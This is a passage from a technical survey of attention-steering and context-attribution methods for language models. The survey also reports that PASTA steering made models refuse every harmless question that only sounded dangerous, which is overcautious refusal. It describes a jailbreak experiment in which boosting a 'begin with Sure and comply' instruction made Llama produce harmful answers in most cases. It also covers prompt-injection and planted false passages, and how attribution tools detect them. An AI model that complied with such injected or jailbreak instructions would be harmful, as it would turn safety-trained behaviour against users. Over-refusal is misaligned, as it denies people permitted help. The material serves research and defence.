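The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of the key that lies in certain directions, and the gain $g$ sets how much of that part to add. To find the directions, Li and colleagues generated short statements and paired each with a question it answers or an unrelated one. For example, "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds" was paired with a question about the manager or about a climate model. They then looked for directions in the keys for "capital" that were associated with the relevant question. A variant, AdaSEKA, stores four sets of directions and mixes them according to the prompt.

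The added term in SEKA can be negative, because a query may point away from $Pk$. A positive gain then lowers attention to the highlighted token. In tests to tune the gain on the model Gemma 3 12B, SEKA's best value for one task was −0.5, and AdaSEKA's best value for another was −5. Users can't assume that a larger gain means more emphasis, so they need test examples to set the gain.

### Choosing heads

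To choose heads, PASTA steers each head individually on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, and keeps those that rank high on all the tasks. For LLaMA-7B, it worked best with 50 to 100 of the model's 1,024 heads. Li and colleagues say this search takes about two hours. SEKA takes one to two minutes, because it only measures how far the keys for the same words move when the question becomes relevant. That time probably doesn't include the search for the best gain and cut-off, which SEKA also needs. SpotLight and InstABoost need no time for choosing heads.

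The evidence seems contradictory on whether to steer all attention heads or only selected ones. Steering all heads with PASTA made LLaMA-7B worse at producing JSON than no steering, but with SpotLight, steering all heads of Llama 3.1 8B worked better than steering single heads or layers. The strength of the edit may explain the difference. PASTA's hundredfold change, applied to every head, leaves little attention for the rest of the prompt, while SpotLight usually aims to give the highlighted part only 10% of the attention.

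### A new fact, an occupation and a pronoun

Li and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks from the original PASTA study. In CounterFact, the prompt contains an old fact and a new one, for example that Kevin Garnett was previously a basketball player and is currently a baseball player, with the new one highlighted. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In Bias in Bios, the model reads a biography with the first sentence highlighted and picks the person's occupation from 28 options. In the third task, the highlighted text is an instruction to replace "she" and "he" with "they".

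An empty answer counted as perfect under the original score for the pronoun task, because it contained no wrong pronouns. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the share of pronouns changed by the share of other words kept.

| Model and task | No steering | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bias in Bios | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
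| Qwen3-8B, pronouns | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Gemma3-4B, CounterFact | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma3-4B, Bias in Bios | 89.9 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Gemma3-4B, pronouns | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 81.5 | 93.8 |

These figures favor PASTA, because Li and colleagues tried three ways of choosing its heads and reported the best result. When PASTA's own two-hour search chose the heads, Gemma3-4B scored 16.1 on pronouns, far below its score without steering. AdaSEKA also had an advantage, because two of its four sets of directions came from training examples for CounterFact and Bias in Bios.

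The CounterFact results are the most impressive, but the task is also the easiest to pass by copying, because the highlighted sentence contains the answer. A high score doesn't show that a model would reason correctly from the new fact. SEKA's learned directions also contributed less here than one might expect, since Qwen3-8B still scored 96.1 with random directions in the same heads. A likely reason is that a random projection keeps, on average, a fixed fraction of the original attention score, so adding it mostly enlarges that score. The learned directions mattered more for pronouns on Gemma3-4B, where random ones reached only 53.6.

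Larger models may not need steering for the other two tasks. On Qwen3-14B, marking the text with asterisks scored 90.9 on Bias in Bios and 98.9 on the pronoun task, slightly higher than SEKA.

### InstABoost on fifteen tasks

Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with instructions to express one of six emotions, to answer as if seeking power or wealth, to avoid toxic language, or to answer questions correctly. In two further "jailbreaking" tasks, they told the model to begin with "Sure," and to comply even if the response might be harmful, and they counted a harmful answer as a success.

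| Method | Persona | Emotion | Jailbreaking | Low toxicity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 86.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 62.5% |
| PASTA | 88.5% | 82.3% | 0.0% | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| SpotLight | 79.0% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| InstABoost | 92.5% | 88.0% | 59.4% | 62.0% | 62.5% |

InstABoost was the most consistent of the three. It did no better than the plain instruction on toxicity and correct answers, but not clearly worse. Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the strength of InstABoost and SpotLight for these tasks but kept PASTA at 0.01, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to PASTA.

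In the jailbreaking experiment, Llama never gave a harmful answer when it received the instruction normally, but it did so in more than half of cases when InstABoost highlighted the instruction. A service that let users highlight any text this way could undermine the model's safety training.

### Too much emphasis

The researchers also had a language model rate the answers' fluency from 0 to 2. For sadness, the plain instruction scored 1.82, PASTA 1.80, InstABoost 1.48 and SpotLight 1.04. With SpotLight's target raised to 40%, the model responded to "How do you define art?" by describing its deep sadness and never mentioned art. With InstABoost, the model still gave an answer about art when the instruction's weights were multiplied by 19. However, the researchers counted any attempt at an answer as relevant, even if it was wrong.

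Guardieiro and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simplified transformer that applies logical rules and divides its attention equally among all the rules that currently apply. If $m$ of these come from the instruction and $k$ from the rest of the text, boosting means that conflicting text must be stronger by a factor of

$$\frac{m\,e^B+k}{m+k}$$

to override the instruction. With one instruction rule, nine others and $e^B=5$, the factor is only 1.4. With 99 others it is 1.04, so the protection nearly disappears in a long text. Meanwhile, each of the nine other rules drops from 10% of the attention to 7%. At PASTA's factor of 100, each would drop to 0.9%, including any that the model needs to answer the question.

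*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) retested PASTA and SpotLight on Llama 3.1 8B and found this kind of damage. One of its benchmarks, IFEval, contains prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". Another combines school maths problems with a required answer format.

| Method | IFEval, all instructions followed | Maths, correct format | Maths, correct answer |
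|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Asterisks | 75.3% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, recommended 0.01 | 66.7% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, 0.1 | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 59.7% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |

PASTA's recommended setting lowered the IFEval score by almost seven points and reduced the model's maths accuracy by over a third, although nearly every answer had the right format. The milder setting scored higher on IFEval than no steering but still lowered maths accuracy. Kang and Kim also call 30% the official setting for SpotLight, but Venkateswaran and Contractor report their results with 10%, which worked much better here too. The milder settings have a slight advantage on IFEval because Kang and Kim used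 that benchmark to choose them.

DIRECTER, Kang and Kim's own method, checks every token before writing it. It multiplies the instruction's keys by 100 and compares the steered prediction with the ordinary one. If the steered model's most likely token has less than half the probability that the ordinary model gives to its own most likely token, DIRECTER steers fewer layers and checks again. If the check keeps failing, it leaves that token unsteered. Adding the same check to PASTA and SpotLight reduced the damage from their stronger settings. However, putting a few worked examples in the prompt worked as well as DIRECTER on the maths problems, and this requires no access to the model's internals.

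A prompt's wording can matter more than steering. Venkateswaran and Contractor report that SpotLight raised the IFEval score of Llama 3.1 8B from 42% to 51%. Kang and Kim's unsteered score for the same model was 73.5%. Both teams had a language model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, but they used different models for the rewriting. The two unsteered scores differ by over 30 points, more than three times SpotLight's gain, though the cause of the difference is unclear.

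### Why more attention may not mean better compliance

A model may follow only one half of a two-part instruction. Venkateswaran and Contractor told models to refuse harmful requests and answer all others. The test included harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "blow up" on social media. When PASTA highlighted the instruction, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question. With SpotLight, models still answered most of these questions at a target of 10%, but fewer as the target rose.

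Similarly, in the original PASTA experiments, GPT-J produced valid JSON in 91.5% of cases with the instruction highlighted, up from 28.8%. But it gave the correct occupation in valid JSON in 18.6% of cases, down from 25.1%. Zhang and colleagues found that steering more heads made the model follow the format more closely but made the content less accurate, and they recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

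Highlighting also can't give a model an ability it lacks, because later layers still have to turn the extra attention into the right words. SpotLight helped models follow instructions about output format and, to a lesser extent, topic and style, but not instructions to be helpful or supportive.

PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost also preserve the proportions of attention within a highlighted span. If a user highlights two instructions and one had been getting a twentieth of the other's attention, it still gets a twentieth afterwards. Venkateswaran and Contractor consider this an advantage because it keeps the model's own relative weighting. A user who wants to increase the weaker instruction's attention relative to the other would need to highlight it alone.

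Some of the benefit may not depend on which words are highlighted. When Kang and Kim applied DIRECTER to random tokens in the prompt, the average IFEval score rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% when DIRECTER scaled the instruction. The random-token score varied by about a point between runs, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain. Still, a higher score after highlighting a span is weak evidence that the model had been neglecting it.

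Users also have to know which part of the prompt matters. SpotLight raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 59% on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs. But the researchers highlighted the facts that the benchmark lists as relevant. Someone asking a real question often doesn't know where the answer is, and finding out which passage a model used is a separate problem.

Highlighting can help even when the user knows only roughly where the relevant text is. Language models tend to miss information in the middle of a long context, and Li and colleagues tested this with 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. Highlighting roughly the fifth to the 25th passage with SEKA helped the models find answers in the middle. Highlighting all 30 made them slightly more likely to miss those answers, and PASTA mostly did worse than no steering. When applied to a suitable number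 of attention heads, SEKA evened out accuracy across answer positions without much loss at the beginning and end.

Over five-turn conversations, models that received the instructions only at the start lost 18.2% of their accuracy on average, compared with 9.3% with SpotLight. Another option is to repeat the instructions at every turn, which reduced the loss from about 20% to 5% in a related test without steering. Combining SpotLight with repetition worked even better.

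### Fast attention code

Modern systems usually compute attention with FlashAttention, which processes tokens in small blocks and never stores the full table of attention weights. For a prompt of 4,362 tokens, the average length in Li and colleagues' speed test, that table would have about 19 million entries per head. PASTA's code needs the table because it edits the weights after the model has computed them. SEKA edits the keys before the model computes the weights, so it can use FlashAttention.

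| Method on Qwen3-8B | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory, ten prompts at once |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 | 27.6 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 GB |

PASTA's overhead comes from its implementation rather than the method itself. Adding a constant $B$ to the scores of highlighted keys has the same effect as giving every query an extra coordinate of 1 and every highlighted key an extra coordinate of $B\sqrt{d_k}$. PASTA and InstABoost could therefore, in principle, also make their changes before FlashAttention runs. SpotLight is harder to adapt because its bias depends on the span's current share of attention, which must be computed first. On IFEval, SpotLight increased the average time for Llama 3.1 8B from 3.70 to 4.91 seconds, and it prevents some memory-saving caching.

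DIRECTER also works with FlashAttention. Its repeated checks make it about 16% slower than an unsteered model, but it was more than twice as fast as SpotLight in Kang and Kim's tests.

### Highlighting moments in a video

*HAS* (Chu and Lao, 2026) applies the idea to video summaries. A separate program gives each frame a highlight score from 0 to 1, based on the user's request. The method then adds the logarithm of this score to the attention scores of the frame's tokens, in selected heads of a model that takes both video and text. At full strength, a frame with a highlight score of 0.5 gets half the weight it would get with a score of 1. The model stays unchanged, but the method learns which heads to steer, and how strongly, from reference summaries.

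Many earlier systems kept only the top-scoring frames and discarded the rest. Chu and Lao want the model to see the whole video so that the summary stays coherent, and they report convincing results on video summarisation benchmarks. Their method rescales the highlight scores so that the lowest in every video is 0, then adds a small constant to each score before taking the logarithm. The model's use of lower-scoring frames depends on this constant. If it were 0.01, the lowest-scoring frame would keep only about a hundredth of its weight relative to the top frame, which is as severe as PASTA's recommended setting. An important moment that the scoring program missed could then almost disappear from the summary.

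## Tracing an answer to passages in the prompt

A user who wants to highlight the right passage first has to know which passage the model is using. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this problem context attribution, which means finding the parts of the prompt's text that led the model to write a given answer. A citation should support a statement, whereas context attribution looks for what caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence caused the false statement even though nothing in the text supports it.

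ContextCite is a version of LIME that deletes sentences instead of hiding image segments. The software splits the text into sentences and deletes a random selection, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. It then runs the model on what is left, not to get a new answer but to record the probability $p$ of the original one. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits a linear surrogate model:

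$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ remains in the text and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The surrogate predicts log odds because a weighted sum can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The fit uses Lasso, which sets most of the weights to zero.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but Lasso can approximate them if only a few sentences matter. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The same runs can be used to score each statement in a longer answer separately.

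Scoring statements separately can miss indirect dependence on the source text. Suppose the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The model computes the probability of the second sentence with the first already written, so deleting the birth date from the source text hardly changes that probability. The age may then appear to have no source, although it depends on the text through the first sentence.

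### Do the scores predict deletions?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate scores with the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS), a measure from research on training data. They repeatedly delete random sets of sentences, each time adding up the scores of the sentences that remain and measuring the probability of the original answer. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and probabilities.

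| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 |

The scores put two of the four cases in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8 instead of 1. The LDS depends only on the order, so doubling every score would not change it. A second measure is how far the log probability of the answer falls when the highest-scoring sentences are deleted.

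ContextCite did at least as well as leave-one-out deletion, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both measures, even with only 32 runs. The tests used two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a developer can't assume they will work on a new model. ContextCite's LDS was lower when it was applied to single words instead of sentences, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

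The LDS suits ContextCite, which fits its surrogate to the same kind of random deletion. The test is fair if the user wants to know what happens when about half of the text is missing, but it is less informative about small changes to the full text. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John.

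### Answering again from the top sentences

Researchers can also use the scores to shorten the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer a question from the full text, scored the sentences with 256 runs, and had the model answer again from only the highest-scoring part. They tested this on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For HotpotQA, they kept every short document that contained one of the top 2 to 16 sentences, and for Natural Questions, they kept the top 8 to 128 sentences. In both datasets, the second answers had a higher average F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

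The scores show what led to the first answer, even if that answer was wrong. Pruning can still help, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the model sometimes finds the right sentences but misinterprets them when other text distracts it. If the model used the wrong sentences, pruning keeps those and may remove the right ones. Pruning is therefore a more drastic edit than highlighting a passage, which leaves the rest of the text in place.

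Pruning would be especially harmful if the top sentence came from an attacker. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document for a model to follow. ContextCite can help find such instructions, since a successful one should have a high score. It ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini.

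In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, into which the researchers had inserted an attack. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, rather than the attack. The model also refused without the attack, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause of the refusal.

### Making deletion cheaper

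Even 32 extra runs per answer are too many for some uses. Leave-one-out deletion, the text version of occlusion, needs one run for each sentence plus one for the full text. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) define the score of sentence $s_i$ as

$$\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\})$$

where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question and $C$ the text. They then combine several ways of approximating it faster.

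The first is to reuse keys and values the model has already computed. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the 50th sentence doesn't change the keys and values for the first 49. Storing these saves about half of the computation in theory, and made the method about 1.6 times as fast in practice.

The second is to score paragraphs before sentences. Suppose a text has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. The software deletes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two with the highest scores, and then deletes each of their 20 sentences in turn from the shortened text. This takes about as much computation as 14 runs on the full text, compared with 100 for deleting each sentence in turn from the full text. It works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on HotpotQA the two had a correlation of 0.97.

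A third approach is to let a smaller model do the scoring. The large model writes the answer, and the small one estimates how much each deletion lowers that answer's probability. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.88. The small model can also produce a shortlist for the large model to check. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of those with unusually high scores in the large model.

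Together, these methods made scoring more than 300 times as fast as before, and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer. However, Liu and colleagues judge AttriBoT by how closely its scores match exact leave-one-out scores, so it shares leave-one-out's weakness of giving near-zero scores to passages that repeat each other.

### Searching by halves

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) addresses repeated passages because an attacker can plant the same false claim several times. It is also meant for errors that no attacker caused. For example, Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the retrieved text included a joke from Reddit. Tracing the answer to the joke would help a developer fix the problem.

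The table compares four scoring methods in two simplified cases. In the first, five passages make the same claim, and any one of them is enough to produce the answer. In the second, the answer requires two facts, each from a different passage, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". The full effect of the passages is 1.

| Method | Score of each of the five copies | Score of each of the two facts |
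|---|---|---|
| Delete only this passage | 0 | 1 |
| Linear surrogate with random deletions | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Give the model only this passage | 1 | 0 |

Shapley values work in both cases but take a lot of computation for long texts. TracLLM reduces the computation by searching through groups of passages. To find the top five of 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25, scores each group as a unit, and keeps the best five. It splits these in half, scores the ten new groups, keeps the best five again, and continues until each group is a single passage. For each random order used to estimate the Shapley values, this takes at most 58 runs instead of 200, and the later runs are shorter.

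TracLLM also averages only a passage's largest contributions, for example the top 20%, whereas Shapley values average over all orders. If a passage has five copies, each contributes only when it comes first among them, in a fifth of all orders, so its average rises from 1/5 to 1. With ten copies, the average would be only 1/2. TracLLM then takes each passage's highest score from several methods, which can include leave-one-out and giving the model only that passage. These changes help find the passages responsible for an answer, but the scores are no longer shares of a total.

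Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage in both simplified cases, as long as it is allowed to return enough passages. The proof assumes exact Shapley values. It doesn't cover mixtures of the two cases, such as an answer that needs two facts, each of which appears twice.

TracLLM was tested on long documents with an instruction inserted at five random places, and on sets of 50 passages retrieved from a database with five planted false ones. Precision is the share of returned passages that were malicious.

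| Method | Inserted instructions (MuSiQue): precision | Seconds | False passages (Natural Questions): precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out failed because of the repetition. TracLLM did best, but giving the model one passage at a time did almost as well in about a hundredth of the time. This simpler method worked well on these attacks because each planted text could generally produce the false answer by itself. It would miss an attack split over two passages, such as one containing the instruction "output Bob's favorite phrase" and another giving the phrase. A developer could sensibly try the simpler method first and use TracLLM if no passage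 produces the answer alone.

### A cost that doesn't depend on length

None of these shortcuts guarantees how close its estimates will be for a real language model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that has such a guarantee, under an assumption about the model. It estimates the leave-one-out values of all tokens together, and the number of model calls it needs doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

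The method treats deletion as gradual. Let $w_i$ be 0 when token $i$ is fully present and 1 when it is fully hidden, and let $\phi(w)$ be the log probability of the original answer. If $\phi$ contained only single effects and interactions between pairs, it would have the form

$$\phi(w)=\phi(0)+b\cdot w+w^\top A\,w$$

Hiding only token $i$ would change the output by $b_i+A_{ii}$. A single backward pass gives all the $b_i$, but the matrix $A$ has an entry for every pair of tokens, which is too many to compute. The method instead draws a random vector $g$ and computes the product $Ag$ in one call, using derivatives. For each token,

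$$g_i\,(Ag)_i=A_{ii}\,g_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}A_{ij}\,g_i\,g_j$$

If the entries of $g$ are independently $1$ or $-1$, the first term is exactly $A_{ii}$ and the rest averages to zero. Each call therefore gives a noisy estimate for every token at once, which Liaw and colleagues call a sketch. Their version uses complex random numbers and also covers interactions among three or more tokens. It then hides the tokens with the noisiest estimates one at a time to get their exact values.

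To reach an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ with 99% probability, the method needs on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

calls, or one per token if that is fewer. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no other method that queries the model in the same way can do better by more than a constant factor.

The assumption is *stability*, which means that interactions must become weaker quickly as they involve more tokens. If $T^{(r)}$ contains all the $r$-way terms, the guarantee requires their combined size to be at most

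$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert_F\le\frac{\alpha}{4^r}$$

for some number $\alpha$. The error is also proportional to $\alpha$, so if $\alpha$ grows with the length of the prompt, keeping the same accuracy takes more calls after all. Whether a model is stable depends partly on how the software hides a token. Liaw and colleagues gradually mask its attention scores, which isn't quite the same as deleting it from the text.

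With the constants in the proof, the guarantee requires more than 110,000 calls for an error of $0.01\alpha$ and a 1% chance of failure. For most prompts, hiding every token in turn would take fewer calls. Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, so far fewer calls may be enough.

The experiment doesn't settle whether stability holds. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. They identified that passage by its gradient and measured its effect exactly, so the sketches had to estimate only the effects of the 11 irrelevant passages. The results were consistent with stability, but they describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that deleting the 12 passages one at a time may be faster.

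### Passages the model has already learned

Deleting a passage from the prompt doesn't remove the same information from the model's weights, so a passage that supports the answer can still get a low leave-one-out score. Suppose a user asks whether a command works in version 1 of a programming library, and the prompt contains a page of documentation that says it does. A model that didn't learn this in training might give the correct answer a probability of 0.95 with the page and 0.05 without it, for a score of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A model that did learn it might give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, for a score of about 0.01, even though the page supports the answer equally well.

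Cohen-Wang and colleagues had mentioned this possibility. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested it by controlling what a model had learned. They divided a collection of cybersecurity documents into two parts and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on only one of them. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they searched both parts for relevant passages and kept the three from each part that GPT-4o rated highest. They shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o smooth them into one document, while keeping track of where each passage came from.

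They first asked whether a method ranks the six passages in the same order before and after fine-tuning. To compare two rankings, they used

$$\text{agreement}=\sum_{d\ge1}\frac{A_d}{2^d}$$

where $A_d$ is the share of passages that the two top-$d$ lists have in common. The first places count most, and identical rankings score 1. Besides ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, the comparison included TokenShapley, which scores tokens using the model's internal representations.

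| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

These figures range from 0.34 to 0.56, while two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average. TracLLM's rankings before and after fine-tuning were therefore hardly more alike than random orderings would be.

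Trinh and colleagues attribute the change to what the models had learned. That is probably part of the explanation, since the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell after fine-tuning, while those from TokenShapley hardly changed. But some of the disagreement may be noise. All six passages were relevant to the question, so several may have had similar scores before fine-tuning, and small random differences could have changed their order. Scoring the same model twice, or fine-tuning it on unrelated text, would help show how much of the change comes from learning the passages.

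The passages also overlapped in content. Qwen3-32B got the same gain in accuracy from the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest as it did from all six. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the other three could partly replace them.

### Telling context from memory

In the second test, the methods had to label each passage as new to the model or already learned. None of them was built to do this, so Trinh and colleagues added rules for turning scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, they labeled a passage as new if it had more than an equal share of the total score, and as learned otherwise. The idea is that if removing a relevant passage barely affects the answer, the model must already have had the information.

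TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B did best, with 52% of labels correct, compared with 50% for guessing. A better cut-off wouldn't have helped, because the scores for the two kinds of passage overlapped almost completely.

The choice of questions made success unlikely. Trinh and colleagues used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages and the original model got wrong. This ensured that fine-tuning had taught the model something relevant. But a model that can answer from the question alone doesn't need the three new passages either, so removing any of the six may have little effect. We should therefore expect near-chance results even from a method that correctly measures the effect of deletion.

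### Is a low score wrong?

One can therefore argue that the scores are right and that low agreement between the rankings is not evidence of a fault. If the fine-tuned model gives the same answer without the passage, the passage had little influence on the answer, and a faithful score should be close to zero. A method whose scores stayed the same after fine-tuning would fail to reflect a real change in the model.

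In reply, Trinh and colleagues distinguish whether the *text* of a passage contributed to the answer from whether the *knowledge* in it did. Deleting the passage can test only the first. They want a high score for any passage that helps produce a correct answer, even if the model also has the information in its weights. That is reasonable, but it is closer to asking which passages support the answer. The reply seems correct about what the scores measure, so calling the scores unfaithful goes too far.

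Attribution scores can mislead when people use them to decide which passages to discard. Software that removes low-scoring passages may remove the page a reader needs to check the answer. The original model might answer just as well without those passages, but a different model given the same shortened text could fail. A passage may score low because it is irrelevant, because another passage repeats it, or because the model learned its content in training.

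If a relevant passage has a low score, one extra run without any of the text helps to explain why. If the answer becomes unlikely, the model needed something in the text, and other passages probably repeat the relevant passage's information. If the answer stays likely, the model can produce it from memory. This run doesn't show which passages contain the remembered facts.

Tracing an answer to passages and checking whether they support it are separate steps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined them by giving Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sentences and asking whether its answer followed from them. This predicted correct answers better than giving it the whole text. But it could wrongly cast doubt on a correct answer that the model produced from memory, because the top-scoring sentences might have little to do with that answer.

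### Explaining a closed model with an open one

Many widely used models are available only through a company's interface, which may show the probabilities of a few likely tokens or none. Researchers often study an open model instead and hope the results carry over. AttriBoT's results with small models suggest that they can within one model family. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this across families, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini series. The closed ones were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which are no longer current.

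Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. For each of 3,270 prompts, they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log odds of "yes" over "no". They then used $r^2$ to compare these changes for every pair of models. Here $r^2$ is the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight line can predict from the other's.

| Median agreement between two models | Sentences | Words |
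|---|---|---|
| Log odds of the answer | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Effect of deleting a part of the prompt | 0.451 | 0.168 |

Two models can agree much more on the answer than on which parts of the text matter, especially when those parts are single words. For comparison, shuffled sentence scores gave 0.175, and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913. Between open and closed models, the median for sentences was 0.404 and the range was 0.031 to 0.555.

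The gap between the rows is partly due to how Chlenski and colleagues pooled the questions. If two models both answer "yes" to one group of questions and "no" to another, their log odds will correlate strongly even if their confidence varies independently within each group. Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", agreement was 0.498 on the log odds and 0.428 on the deletions. When both models were right, they agreed more on the deletions than on the log odds. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models generally reach the same answers for different reasons, but an $r^2$ of 0.451 is still low for using one model to explain another.

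AttriBoT's correlation of 0.94 corresponds to an $r^2$ of about 0.88, almost twice as high. AttriBoT used models from one family and questions whose answers were often stated in a particular sentence. Chlenski and colleagues also found high agreement between two closely related Llama models (0.826), but only 0.561 between Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so models from the same family are not always good stand-ins for each other.

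Attention weights were even more misleading, because comparing them alone would suggest that the models worked alike. The average attention that open models gave to each part of the prompt was very similar (median $r^2$ of 0.904), but it barely predicted the effect of deletions in another model (0.002).

An open model can still be useful for some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a text had the largest effect on GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time, and guessing at random 29%. In the other two thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its own answer didn't help identify the prompts where its predictions were reliable.

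Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring how well a stand-in agrees with the closed model on the specific task and kind of explanation before relying on it. Developers can do this only if the closed model's interface returns probabilities, in which case they can also run the deletions on the closed model itself. The stand-in then saves money or allows experiments on internal computations that the interface doesn't expose.

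Deletion is still possible when the interface returns only text. Wang and colleagues adapted TracLLM to this case by having the model write a new answer after each deletion and measuring how closely its wording matched the original. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid repeated queries by training a separate network on a closed model's prompts and responses. This network learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences, and a second network uses this to identify the likely sources of a new answer. They describe the result as observational, not causal, because a sentence could rank highly if it usually accompanies that kind of answer, even if deleting it would change nothing.
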